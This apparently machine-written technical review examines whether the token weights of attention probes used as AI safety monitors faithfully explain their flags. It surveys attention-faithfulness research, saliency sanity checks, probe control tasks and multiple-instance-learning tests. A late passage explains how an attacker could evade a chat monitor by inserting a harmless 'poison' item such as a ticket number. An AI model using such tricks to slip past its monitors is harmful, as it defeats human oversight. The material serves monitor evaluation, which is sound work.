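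A probe with one learned query belongs with the single-text classifiers. Vashishth and colleagues concluded that the attention weights in these models act as a gate, which lets more of some words through, and don't explain the prediction. A model may still rely on these weights once trained, even if it could have learned to do without them. Replacing the weights with equal ones in the already trained IMDb model lowered accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 0.8 when the model was trained with equal weights from the start.

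Annotators also judged whether the three words with the highest weights were relevant to the prediction. On IMDb, they approved 84% of the original maps and 12% of the shuffled ones, but shuffling lowered accuracy only from 91% to 84%. The original maps looked much more sensible, although the predictions seldom depended on the difference.

### Later objections

The reply to Jain and Wallace weakened their argument but didn't prove that attention explains a model's predictions. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, pointed out that an adversary trained for a different goal is a different model from the one being explained. In their view, it can be used to rebut the argument from altered weights but not to measure how faithful the original weights are. Other researchers have trained models to show misleading attention weights with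 little loss of accuracy, so high accuracy doesn't show that a model's attention weights are faithful. Madsen and colleagues tested faithfulness by masking highly ranked words and retraining the model. They found that the faithfulness of attention varied widely by task, and that attention was among the better measures on most of their datasets.

Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, also thought the reply did not show that attention explains anything. They asked the narrower question of whether high weights fall on the encoder outputs that carry the most information about the model's prediction. For each dataset, they grouped the outputs by the rank of their weight and estimated how much information each group carried. With a BiLSTM and the two-layer kind of attention, the rank correlation between weight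 and information averaged 0.92. When the weights came from a single multiplication by a learned vector, as in the simplest attention probes, the correlation averaged 0.45 over all encoders.

Even the high figure is weak support for a map of one text, because it describes ranks averaged over a dataset and concerns the encoder's outputs rather than the words. When Wen and colleagues trained adversaries using Wiegreffe and Pinter's method, the correlation fell by less than 0.1. If two very different sets of weights both score well, a reviewer can't use the measure to decide which one to believe. The correlation was also less reliable when the weights were close together.

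In 2024, Lopardo and colleagues judged that the debate had neither proved nor disproved that attention explains a model's output. People still use attention weights as explanations. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), which covers models that predict the laws relevant to a legal case, defends attention with Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument that an explanation need not be the only one. It also tests the highlighted sentences by removing them and seeing how the predictions change, which supports its use of attention better than the argument does.

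### Learning which heads to trust

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) presents AT2, a method that estimates which parts of a prompt influenced a language model's answer. AT2 uses the model's own attention weights and is trained to predict the effect of removing text. Each layer of the model has many attention heads, each with its own weights. A common shortcut is to average the weights over all heads, which counts every head equally. In one of the paper's examples, a question about field goals in a football game, one head put high weights on the relevant distances, while two others put high weights on unrelated parts of the passage.

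AT2 learns a coefficient $\theta_{l,h}$ for each head $h$ in each layer $l$. The score of a piece of text $i$ is

$$\text{influence}_i = \sum_{l}\sum_{h} \theta_{l,h}\, A_{l,h}(i)$$

where $A_{l,h}(i)$ is the attention that the head gives to the piece while the model writes its answer. To train the coefficients, the researchers blocked the model's attention to a random half of the pieces, on average, and recorded how probable the original answer still was. They did this 32 times for each of 2,000 examples and adjusted the coefficients until the summed scores of the remaining pieces tracked those probabilities. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but only once. A new answer then needs no removals at all.

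AT2 was tested on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini with tasks such as summarizing news and answering questions from documents. It was also tested on a small DeepSeek reasoning model, where it traced final answers back to the model's written reasoning. One measure was how much the answer's probability fell when the five top-scoring pieces of text were removed, and another was how well the scores predicted the effects of random removals. AT2 consistently beat both average attention and gradients. It performed about as well as methods that run many removals for every new answer, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly. Coefficients trained on general examples worked nearly as well as those trained on the task itself. Computing the scores took less than half the time of a single run of the model.

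When the researchers kept only the passages that AT2 scored highest and asked the model again, it gave better answers to questions that draw on several documents.

These results show that attention weights can reliably indicate influence once training has identified the useful heads. However, both measures are based on removing text, and AT2 is trained to predict the effects of removing text. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) reports that such measures tend to favor removal-based methods, and that another measure ranked the methods quite differently. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also distinguish text that influenced an answer from text that supports it, which is similar to the distinction between faithfulness and localization in a monitor's flags.

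### What carries over to a probe

For a probe, the equal-weights baseline is mean pooling, which developers often train anyway. McKenzie and colleagues found that learned attention weights did only slightly better on their data. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, attention did worse than the mean, but training on equal numbers of harmful and safe examples helped substantially. On one of the datasets, it nearly closed the gap for short replies but not for long ones. If a probe does worse than the mean, its weights are a poor guide to where the evidence is, although they still affect its score.

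Comparing random starts also takes little extra work. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* already trained three copies of its sycophancy probe and averaged them. If the three maps disagree on a chat, the average hides that disagreement, which a reviewer would want to know about.

Serrano and Smith's finding about encoders probably applies more strongly to language models, which mix information between tokens over dozens of layers. In models such as Llama, tokens receive information only from earlier tokens, so a flag can reflect something earlier in the chat but not anything later.

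The 2019 encoders could also adapt to the attention layer during training, whereas the activations a probe is trained on stay fixed. Wen and colleagues tested a similar setup by freezing a trained encoder and training a new attention layer on top. The new attention weights tracked the informative outputs at least as well as the original ones had. But the encoder had already been trained for the same task, and the attention layer was more flexible than a single query.

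AT2 learns a coefficient for each attention head, which doesn't help a probe with one query. Such a probe has only one head, and multiplying all its weights by the same positive number doesn't change how the tokens rank. A developer could instead use the language model's own heads to predict how the monitor's score would change if parts of the chat were missing. The coefficients would have to be learned again for that score, because Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained AT2 to predict changes in the probability of an answer.

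## What can randomization tests show about a monitor's flags?

In a randomization test, researchers destroy some of what a monitor has learned, redraw its map of flagged tokens and check whether the map has changed. If it hasn't, the map doesn't depend on what was destroyed and so doesn't explain that part of what the monitor learned, however sensible it looks. A changed map doesn't show that the flagged tokens are the right ones.

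### The original tests on images

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested methods that produce maps highlighting the pixels behind an image classifier's decision. In their parameter test, they replaced a trained network's learned weights with random ones and compared the maps of the same image before and after. They did this cumulatively, from the output layer down until the whole network was random, and also to one layer at a time while leaving the others trained. In their label test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. That network could only guess on new images. If a method produces the same map for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, the map can't depend on how images relate to labels.

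They compared maps with Spearman's rank correlation, which has the same scale as Kendall's $\tau$. They computed it once with the sign of each pixel's importance and once without. For photographs, they added two measures of visual structure. To see how unrelated maps would score, they compared real maps with random noise on 50 photographs, and every measure was within 0.005 of zero.

Plain gradients and GradCAM, which computes a coarse map from a late layer of the network, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing the gradient, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every layer was random. For a network that estimates a child's bone age from an X-ray, guided backpropagation's maps before and after randomization were virtually indistinguishable.

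Methods that multiply the gradient by the input gave mixed results. In one example, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomized much of the network. The rank correlation stayed high when signs were ignored, but the correlation with signs fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Attention weights have no signs, so attention maps allow only the unsigned comparison, which did not detect this change.

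The failed maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier or training data. But a person who sees the outline of a bird, and knows that the network answered "bird", can easily take the outline as the reason for that answer. Adebayo and colleagues traced part of the resemblance to the architecture. In a small network with one layer of filters, the gradient at a pixel depends on which neighboring units are active. That pattern is the same throughout an even patch of sky but changes at the border of an object, so edges show up even when the filters are random.

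The equivalent for text might be a program that shades the rarest words. In the office-network chat, it would probably shade "credentials". Its shading would be the same for a cyberattack monitor and a sycophancy monitor, because it doesn't use either monitor.

### What failing and passing mean

Adebayo and colleagues reject a method for a task if its maps don't depend on something the task depends on. A map that would be the same for any monitor can't explain why this monitor flagged this chat. The rare-word program therefore doesn't explain the score, but a reviewer could still find it useful for skimming. It might highlight the right sentence by luck, or because harmful requests often contain rare words.

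Passing the tests shows much less than failing them. Suppose a program shades tokens at random, using the monitor's parameters as the seed. Any change to the parameters produces a completely new map, so the program passes both tests even though its maps have nothing to do with the evidence.

It can also be hard to tell whether a method has really failed. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that a standard picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit. A trained network should respond to the digit, and a random network may well do so too. The two networks' maps could then be similar because of the pictures, not because of a flaw in the method.

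Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the maps for a trained network and a random one ought to differ. In one, they joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from one of two groups. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both objects for a random one. Plain gradients did the same, so both methods passed. Yona and Greenfeld accepted that an explanation must depend on the model, but they thought the test might be too weak for choosing between methods. They relied on example maps rather than a large measurement, but the examples are enough to show that a method that fails on one task can pass on another.

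A similar test for a monitor could use a chat with two conspicuous passages, such as a news report about a bank hack and a request to copy the payroll database. The right answer is clear in this chat, so a map that shades both passages for every version of the monitor has failed. It is less clear that a map has failed if it shades "credentials" for both a trained and a random monitor in a chat with nothing else of note.

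The test result also depends on the model and the measure of similarity. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) ran the tests on three systems that find objects in photographs. They scored how much the maps changed, and the score depended more on the system than on the explanation method. With one system, guided backpropagation produced a checkerboard pattern after randomization. The pattern moved across the image, but the measure still gave a high similarity score because the kind of pattern stayed the same.

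Maps of text changed more readily than maps of images. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) applied the tests to BERT, a language model they had trained to classify movie reviews. They used integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one and multiplies the result by the input. On images, that multiplication had preserved the outline of the object. On text, the similarity between maps fell to around zero once they randomized the top layer. A word's score is a sum over hundreds of numbers that have no visible pattern, and their positive and negative parts tend to cancel out.

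Shuffling the labels also changed the text maps a lot, but barely changed a standard measure of how well the maps tracked the model's output. This makes sense because a map can be faithful to a classifier that has learned nonsense. The experiments covered only a few sentences and did not test attention pooling.

### Can the probe learn arbitrary labels?

Probes raise a further problem because they are themselves trained. A probe that predicts a property well may be using information the language model computed, or it may have memorized which words go with which label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a measure of this memorization, called selectivity. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of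 45 tags and used that tag wherever the word appeared. The tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can learn them only by memorizing words. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
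| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes were about equally accurate on the real task. The larger network learned random tags nearly as well, so its high accuracy is weak evidence of what ELMo represents. Even the linear probe learned most of the random tags. A linear monitor could probably do something similar and act partly as a list of memorized words. It would have fewer chances to memorize, though, because it gets one label per text, while Hewitt and Liang's probes had a label for every word in nearly 40,000 sentences.

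Later researchers disputed what selectivity measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that selectivity favors probes that are bad at memorizing, and that a more complex, more accurate probe gives a better picture of what the model knows. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the language model was random, so the control score depends on the activations as well as the probe. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that control tasks are unnecessary when every test word is new to the probe, since it can't have memorized those words. A developer could test a monitor this way, using harmful chats that share no telltale words with the training set.

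Shuffling the labels of whole texts is a different test, although people often describe the two similarly. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), for example, defines a control task simply as one that assigns random labels to inputs. If the labels follow no rule, no probe can predict them for new texts.

This limits what the closest published test of an attention probe can show. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict which of four answers the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 would choose. It was right 87.98% of the time, while an identical probe trained on random labels was right 28.24% of the time. They took this as evidence that the probe reads out information already in the activations instead of computing the answer itself. But even a very powerful probe would have scored near chance if trained on random labels. The result does show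 that nothing about the test answers leaked into training. The paper compares the two probes' accuracy but not the tokens they weighted.

Shuffled labels are more informative when researchers use them to measure how well a method does by chance. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a probe with 8,192 inputs and only 100 examples, which would fit its training data perfectly even if the inputs were unrelated to the labels. The researchers shuffled the labels and repeated the whole procedure, including the choice of settings, 200 times for each layer. They required the real accuracy to beat the shuffled results.

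Shuffling labels within groups can also test whether a probe has learned more than a suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that separate successes from failures using activations at different positions in a model's written reasoning. Success rates differed by position, so a probe could have scored well by recognizing position alone. The researchers shuffled labels only among activations at the same position, which kept each position's success rate intact. The probes with real labels beat those with shuffled labels in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. A monitor's developer could similarly shuffle labels among chats of similar length.

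A probe can also beat a random baseline using only vocabulary. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* tests a simple probe on 11 collections of texts, leaving each collection out of training when testing on it. The probe's average AUROC was 0.728, compared with 0.557 for random directions given the same chance to pick the best result. A classifier that only counted words also averaged 0.728. These averages hide large differences. On one set of compliance cases, the probe scored 0.783 and the word counter 0.523. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses both kinds of check, one with shuffled labels and one with a classifier given only short strings of characters.

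### Trained and random language models

Randomizing the language model tests whether a probe needs anything the model has learned. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), four kinds of probe perfectly separated true from false statements about animals using the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. New probes on the same model with random weights scored between 0.50 and 0.58. The result was less clear-cut in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025), where probes predicting labels for short stories kept about 40% of their accuracy on a completely re-initialized model. The tasks may explain the difference, since a story's words can reveal its theme, but the words in a sentence about animals reveal little about whether it is true.

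Sparse autoencoders have done less well in this comparison. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted them to trained and randomized versions of open language models from the Pythia family, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Another language model described each autoencoder feature, and they scored how well the descriptions predicted where the features were active. In many settings, the scores were similar for trained and randomized models.

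Features in random models tended to respond to one word or a few, even in later layers, while features in trained models became less tied to particular words in those layers. A feature that responds only to "credentials" is easy to describe and gets a good score. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a sharper contrast. Its search for readable features in the raw dimensions of three models found no coherent ones when the weights were random. The little signal that remained came from similarities between the words' initial representations, which random layers partly preserve.

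In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact and froze parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. These partly frozen autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on predicting concepts from single features (0.69 against 0.72). Good scores on these measures therefore don't show that training found the right features. The same could be true of an attention probe that would stay accurate with a random query.

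### Tests for an attention probe

No one appears to have published these tests for the token weights of a safety monitor, so we have to predict the results from the probe's formula. Some of these predictions could turn out to be wrong in practice.

If a developer randomizes $v$, which sets the values, and leaves the query $q$ alone, every value changes and the score becomes meaningless, but the map of weights stays exactly the same. The developer can know this without running an experiment. By the standard of Adebayo and colleagues, the map of weights is therefore unfit for any task that depends on what the probe counts as harmful. A map of contributions passes this test because it includes the values.

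Swapping the labels "harmful" and "safe" throughout the training data leads to the same conclusion. With the usual training loss and mirrored starting values for $v$, training produces the same query and the opposite $v$. A monitor of safe chats would then have the same map of weights as a monitor of harmful ones.

**Re-initializing the probe.** The obvious parameter test is to reset the probe to its starting values and compare the resulting map with the trained one, but this reveals almost nothing for some probes. EleutherAI starts the query at zero, so if the position term is also zero, the reset probe weights every token equally. Any trained map that highlights a word differs from this uniform map, so even a probe trained on nonsense would pass the test.

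The direction the query takes from there matters more. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (2025) proves, for a simplified model of the data, that a query starting near zero begins to line up with the signal after two training steps. In a real monitor, the "signal" is whatever best predicts the labels, which could be a shortcut.

A better comparison is with probes trained the same way on shuffled labels. In the formula for training the query, each token's contribution is proportional to its activation, so tokens with unusually large activations could end up with high weights whatever the labels are. This gives some reason to expect the real and shuffled maps to overlap. If a token is dark on the real map and on most of the shuffled ones, the labels don't explain why it is dark.

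Counting how many of their darkest tokens two maps share is closer to what a reviewer sees than a rank correlation over all 6,000 tokens, which mostly reflects the order of tokens that nobody would notice. Two unrelated maps that each flag 20 of the 6,000 tokens would share 0.07 tokens on average. A developer should also retrain with the real labels from a new random start, because maps can differ between starts even when the labels are the same.

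With 200 shuffles, a developer could check how often each token gets as much weight by chance as it does on the real map. But about 30 of the 6,000 tokens would, by chance, get more weight on the real map than on any shuffled map, and most maps flag fewer tokens than that.

The test can also be too easy to pass. When $v$ has more numbers than there are training texts, $v$ alone can usually fit any set of labels. The query may then barely change during training, which leaves the shuffled maps nearly blank and makes the real map look distinctive by comparison. The developer should check how even the weights are before interpreting the difference.

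**A random query.** The developer replaces $q$ with a random list of numbers that has the same norm (its length as a vector). The norms should match because scaling up a query makes its weights more uneven. Doubling the query in the three-word example would change the weights from 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 to about 0.88, 0.11 and 0.005, without changing how the words rank. Even with equal norms, a random query may give more even weights than the real one, because training can turn the query toward directions in which the activations vary most. The comparison would be fairer if the developer adjusted the random query until its weights were as uneven as the real ones.

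The two maps will almost certainly differ, so comparing accuracy is more useful. The developer can freeze the random query and train the rest of the probe, as Korznikov and colleagues did with autoencoders. If that probe detects harmful chats as well as the original does, the original's accuracy is no evidence that its query has found the harmful tokens.

This test should be repeated with many random queries, and the spread of the results matters more than their average. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with simple probes that use only the last token. Random directions had an average AUROC near 0.5 in all six models, but symmetry guarantees that average because reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.8 into 0.2. The individual results also stayed close to 0.5, which is more informative because symmetry doesn't guarantee it.

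**Position alone.** EleutherAI's probe adds a learned number $m$ times the token's position $j$ to the quantity inside the exponential. Setting the query to zero leaves only this term:

$$a_j = \frac{\exp(m j)}{\sum_k \exp(m k)}$$

If $m$ is 0.01, the last 100 tokens of a long chat get 63% of the weight, whatever their content. A developer can draw this position-only map next to the full one. If the two maps flag nearly the same tokens, the full map mostly shows where the chat ends. Probes without a position term could still pick up position from the activations. To test for this, the developer could average the weights at each position over many chats and check how much of a single chat's map the average reproduces.

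The sycophancy probe in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* would be a good candidate for this check, because the heavily weighted answer word is in the same place in sycophantic and candid replies.

In the **random language model** test, the developer gives the monitored model random weights, computes new activations for the training texts and trains a new probe on them. Retraining is essential because the old probe's query has no meaningful relation to the new activations. Heap and colleagues ran one version of their test with the model's original word representations and another with random ones, and a developer could run both versions.

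If the new probe flags the same words, the original map may depend only on which words are in the chat. Those words could still be the right ones, but the map would not be evidence that the language model had understood the request. For monitors of harmful requests, the new probe might do fairly well, given how often a word counter matched a real probe in the compliance audit. It should do much worse on a chat where the user asks for the payroll database in ordinary office language.

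## Do the weights find the right items when the answer is known?

The weights usually find the right items, but not reliably. In tests on artificial data, some classifiers that labeled every bag correctly gave their highest weights to the wrong items. Real text rarely comes with a list of the tokens that matter, so the researchers in 2019 had to compare attention with other uncertain measures. Researchers who build artificial bags choose the rule for the label, so they know which items satisfy it. They train a classifier on the bag labels alone and then compare its weights with those items.

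### Accurate classifiers with useless maps

Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez (2022), in *Is Attention Interpretation?*, tested the attention pooling of Ilse and colleagues in this way. Each bag held 250 items of one kind: points described by four numbers, images of handwritten digits, or protein measurements from single breast-tumor cells. A bag of digits was positive if it contained a 3 under the "at least one" rule, both a 3 and a 9 under the AND rule, or either a 3 or a 9 but not both under the XOR rule. The bags of points and cells followed the same three rules.

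For each of the nine combinations of data and rule, Haab and colleagues tried many configurations of settings such as layer sizes and learning rate. They kept the five with the best accuracy on bags held out from training, and trained each one 100 times from different random starts. For each run, they computed an item-level AUROC, which measures how well the weights picked out the important items in positive bags. They called a configuration bad if at least 10% of its runs scored below 0.65.

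| Data | Rule | Mean item AUROC | Bad configurations | Largest spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | At least one | 0.75 | 1 of 5 | 0.74 |
| Points | AND | 0.59 | 5 of 5 | 0.69 |
| Points | XOR | 0.72 | 5 of 5 | 0.28 |
| Digits | At least one | 0.80 | 0 of 5 | 0.41 |
| Digits | AND | 0.69 | 2 of 5 | 0.42 |
| Digits | XOR | 0.84 | 2 of 5 | 0.83 |
| Cells | At least one | 0.76 | 1 of 5 | 0.62 |
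| Cells | AND | 0.75 | 3 of 5 | 0.81 |
| Cells | XOR | 0.77 | 3 of 5 | 0.63 |

The last column gives the gap between the best and worst maps among the most accurate tenth of a configuration's runs, for whichever of the five configurations has the largest gap.

The averages are all above 0.5, so the weights carry information about which items matter. But a developer who trains one model gets one map, which may be far from the average. With points and the "at least one" rule, every run of the five configurations had a validation accuracy of 100%, yet item AUROC varied by 0.74 between runs of the same configuration. Since AUROC can't exceed 1, the worst of those maps scored 0.26 or less, which means it mostly ranked the important items below the unimportant ones. A developer could not have used validation accuracy to tell it from the best map.

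Accuracy somewhat predicted map quality for points under the AND and XOR rules, where the rank correlation between the two averaged 0.50 and 0.65, respectively. In the other seven cases, the correlation was between −0.03 and 0.12.

The way the bags were built helps explain how a perfect classifier can have a useless map. Under the "at least one" rule, about half the items in a positive bag were important. Unimportant items were centered on 0 in all four numbers and important ones on 1, so the average over all items is about 0.5 for a positive bag and 0 for a negative one. With 250 items per bag, random variation in that average is less than 0.1. Equal weights would therefore classify almost perfectly, so training on the labels would do little to push the weights toward the important items.

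Harmful tokens may make up a much smaller share of a chat than important items did of the test bags. Haab and colleagues report that changing the proportion of important items made little difference, except when those items were extremely rare or the bags were very small, so their figures may not apply to a chat with three harmful tokens among 6,000. A plain average would do badly on such a chat, so the weights would matter more, but training would also have fewer examples to learn them from.

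The bad maps could still look convincing. Their models gave nearly equal weights to most items and much higher weights to a small minority, which were not always important. On a heat map, that minority would stand out as clearly as a real finding. Despite such results, some researchers use attention in place of the missing item labels, as *Probabilistic smooth attention for deep multiple instance learning in medical imaging* (2025) describes.

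### Averaging twenty maps

Haab and colleagues also tried ensembling. They averaged the weights of 20 models on each bag, using models that either shared one configuration or came from several. In six of the nine cases, both kinds of ensemble eliminated maps with an item AUROC below 0.65. With points and the AND rule, 69.3% of single models produced such maps, compared with 32.0% of ensembles with one configuration and 15.3% of ensembles with several. With digits and the AND rule, the corresponding shares were 12.3%, 5.3% and 6.0%.

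With points and the "at least one" rule, ensembles from a single configuration averaged 5.3% over five configurations, no better than single models. Mixing configurations reduced the figure to zero. Averaging the maps failed badly for some of the five configurations, and Haab and colleagues suspected that the models in those ensembles disagreed about which items mattered. They suggested letting each model vote on the important items, but did not test this.

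Training 20 probes takes little compute, because the developer can compute the language model's activations once and reuse them, so using several configurations seems worthwhile. But agreement among the probes doesn't show that their shared map is right, since all 20 could have learned the same shortcut from the same training chats.

Random starts can affect accuracy as well as maps. *Reducing Variability of Multiple Instance Learning Methods for Digital Pathology* (2025) reports that the performance of MIL methods varies widely between runs, and proposes a way to reduce this without losing the best performance. Steadier accuracy wouldn't necessarily mean steadier maps, since accuracy only weakly predicted map quality in most of Haab and colleagues' tests.

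### Evidence for and against a label

Haab and colleagues tested whether the weights found the important items, but not whether a map could distinguish evidence for a label from evidence against it. In *CAR-MIL*, Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026) measured both, using two digit tasks from the earlier xMIL project. In Four Bags, the label records whether a bag contains an 8, a 9, both or neither. In Adjacent Pairs, a bag is positive if it contains two consecutive digits from 0 to 4, so a 4 is evidence only if the bag also contains a 3.

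Their method adds a second attention layer, the counterfactual branch, to a standard model. Both layers use the same item features and the same final classifier, so their predictions can differ only because their weights do. Training minimizes the sum of three penalties:

$$L = L_{\text{cls}} + \alpha L_{\text{diff}} + \lambda L_{\text{div}}$$

$L_{\text{cls}}$ penalizes wrong predictions by the main branch. $L_{\text{diff}}$ is high unless the main branch supports the correct label more strongly than the counterfactual branch. $L_{\text{div}}$ grows with the distance between the two branches' attention scores before the softmax. $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ set the strength of the last two penalties. The counterfactual branch has to reduce support for the correct label through small changes to the attention scores, so it tends to take weight away from the items that support the label most. Chraki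 and colleagues use its weights to locate the evidence against the label.

They scored the maps by the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect ranking scores 100, and a random one scores close to the percentage of items that are relevant. The "both" columns average the scores for finding supporting and opposing items.

| Source of the map | Four Bags, supporting | Four Bags, both | Adjacent Pairs, supporting | Adjacent Pairs, both |
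|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 30.6 | 31.2 | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| Standard attention | 86.8 | 53.1 | 76.9 | 61.5 |
| Additive MIL, item scores | 76.4 | 76.8 | 66.7 | 67.6 |
| Standard model, one item at a time | 87.9 | 87.7 | 78.5 | 78.5 |
| CAR-MIL | 86.8 | 89.7 | 85.7 | 84.6 |

The standard model classified Four Bags almost perfectly, with a whole-bag AUROC of 99.1 out of 100. But its map scored 53.1 for finding both kinds of evidence, compared with 89.7 for CAR-MIL. Both methods scored 86.8 on supporting items, so the gap comes entirely from the opposing ones. An average of 53.1 implies that the standard model scored about 19 on opposing items, which is worse than random.

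The standard map scored low because its weights have no sign, so the 53.1 doesn't show that the standard model chose the wrong digits. Chraki and colleagues counted the map's lowest weights as evidence against a label. Under the rules of Four Bags, no digit counts against its own bag's label. An 8 counts only against labels the bag doesn't have, such as "9 but no 8". The same 8 would therefore need a high weight as support for one label and a low weight as evidence against another, but a standard map has only one weight per item. CAR-MIL has a second map to supply the other weight.

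The standard model had learned the difference. When Chraki and colleagues ran it on one item at a time, its scores reached 87.7, only two points below CAR-MIL. An attention probe needs no extra method for this, because a token pooled by itself has a weight of 1, which makes the probe's score the token's value plus any constant. CAR-MIL had a larger lead on Adjacent Pairs, where one digit's role depends on another, but that lead was about 6 points, and CAR-MIL's results had a standard deviation of 5.2 over ten runs.

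A method's success on a benchmark chosen by its developers is weak evidence that it will work elsewhere. Chraki and colleagues selected two existing tasks where signed evidence helps, and they decided how to convert the competing methods' maps. On real slides with outlined tumors, one version of CAR-MIL raised the score for finding tumor patches from 93.2 to 94.8, while another lowered it to 91.7. In the same comparison, TransMIL, a larger attention model, had an AUROC of 99.9 for whole slides but scored only 28.2 for finding the tumor patches. TransMIL computes its attention approximately, which may account for part of that gap.

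### When the evidence is missing from the text

A classifier can also learn to call a bag positive because something is absent, which breaks the usual MIL assumption that a positive bag must contain a positive item. Raff and Holt (2023), in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, designed tests that expose such classifiers. In their basic test, every negative training bag and no positive one contained a conspicuous "poison" item. The positive bags contained real positive items, which were slightly harder to detect than the poison. A classifier could learn to detect the positive items or to call every bag without the poison positive.

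For the test bags, Raff and Holt moved the poison from the negative bags to the positive ones. This shouldn't affect a classifier that looks for positive items, but one that relies on the absence of poison will get every answer wrong. Ilse and colleagues' attention pooling had an AUROC of 1.000 in training and 0.000 on the test bags, as did three other popular designs. An older design that takes the maximum of the item scores had a test AUROC of 1.000. If each item's score is fixed, adding an item can never lower the maximum, so this design can't use the poison as evidence that a bag is negative.

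Passing such a test doesn't prove that a classifier respects the assumption. Attention pooling passed a second test perfectly, although that test also included poison, and it narrowly failed a third. One method that deliberately ignores the assumption passed the basic test. Raff and Holt therefore recommend using the tests only to rule methods out.

In a chat monitor, the poison could be a support-ticket number. Suppose that every harmless office chat in the training data quoted one and no attack did. A probe might learn a value of −10 for ticket numbers and 2 for almost everything else. If a ticket number gets 90% of the weight, the score is

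$$0.9 \times (-10) + 0.1 \times 2 = -8.8$$

Without a ticket number, the score is 2 whatever the user asked for, so a monitor with a threshold of 1 flags the chat. The map might still shade "credentials", "quietly" and "tonight", but the score is high because the ticket number is missing. Dropping any of the shaded words from the pool leaves the score at 2. A map of contributions would also mislead the reviewer, since it would show positive evidence spread over the whole chat.

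An attacker could evade this monitor by pasting in a ticket number. Raff and Holt point to similar "good word" attacks, in which attackers got past commercial antivirus software by adding harmless content to their files. Maximum pooling offers less protection in a language model than in their test, where the item scores were fixed. A ticket number early in the chat changes the activations of every later token and could lower all their values.

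*A Vector Symbolic Approach to Multiple Instance Learning* (2025) repeats the criticism that most deep MIL methods, including newly published ones, don't respect the assumption, but says such methods may work better in some circumstances. Monitoring may be one of them, since a developer may want a signed contract for security testing to lower the score. But the monitor may then flag a chat because such a contract is missing.

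### Items that carry information about one another

In Haab and colleagues' bags, each item's features described only that item, whereas a token's activation also carries information about other tokens. When items share information, it is harder for a monitor trained on whole-text labels to learn where the evidence is.

Jang and Kwon (2024), in *Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?*, studied when a classifier can learn item labels from bag labels alone. Their theory guarantees this for conjunctive pooling, which scores each item separately and then averages the scores with attention weights, but not for standard attention, which averages the items' features before scoring. On artificial bags, both designs had an AUROC of about 0.95 for whole bags, but for single items standard attention had 0.73 and conjunctive pooling 0.95. A linear attention probe gives the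 same score whether it averages before or after scoring, so switching to conjunctive pooling would not change that score.

The guarantee also requires each item's score to depend on that item's own features. Jang and Kwon tested this on artificial time series, measuring how well the methods ranked the important moments, where 1 is perfect. When a network mixed information between moments before scoring them, the result fell from 0.676 to 0.523. Using the mixed information only to set the weights raised it to 0.714. In a chat monitor, both the weights and the values come from activations that mix information between tokens.

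Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) encountered an extreme form of the problem in written reasoning in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*. They tried to find the first wrong step in a math solution, using labels that recorded only whether the final answer was right. Each item was the solution up to a certain step, so the last item included all the others and was enough to predict the label. With maximum pooling, the model's estimated probability of an error stayed near zero until the last step and then rose sharply, even though the mistakes could be anywhere. They expected attention pooling to be prone to the same failure, because it could put all its weight on the last item.

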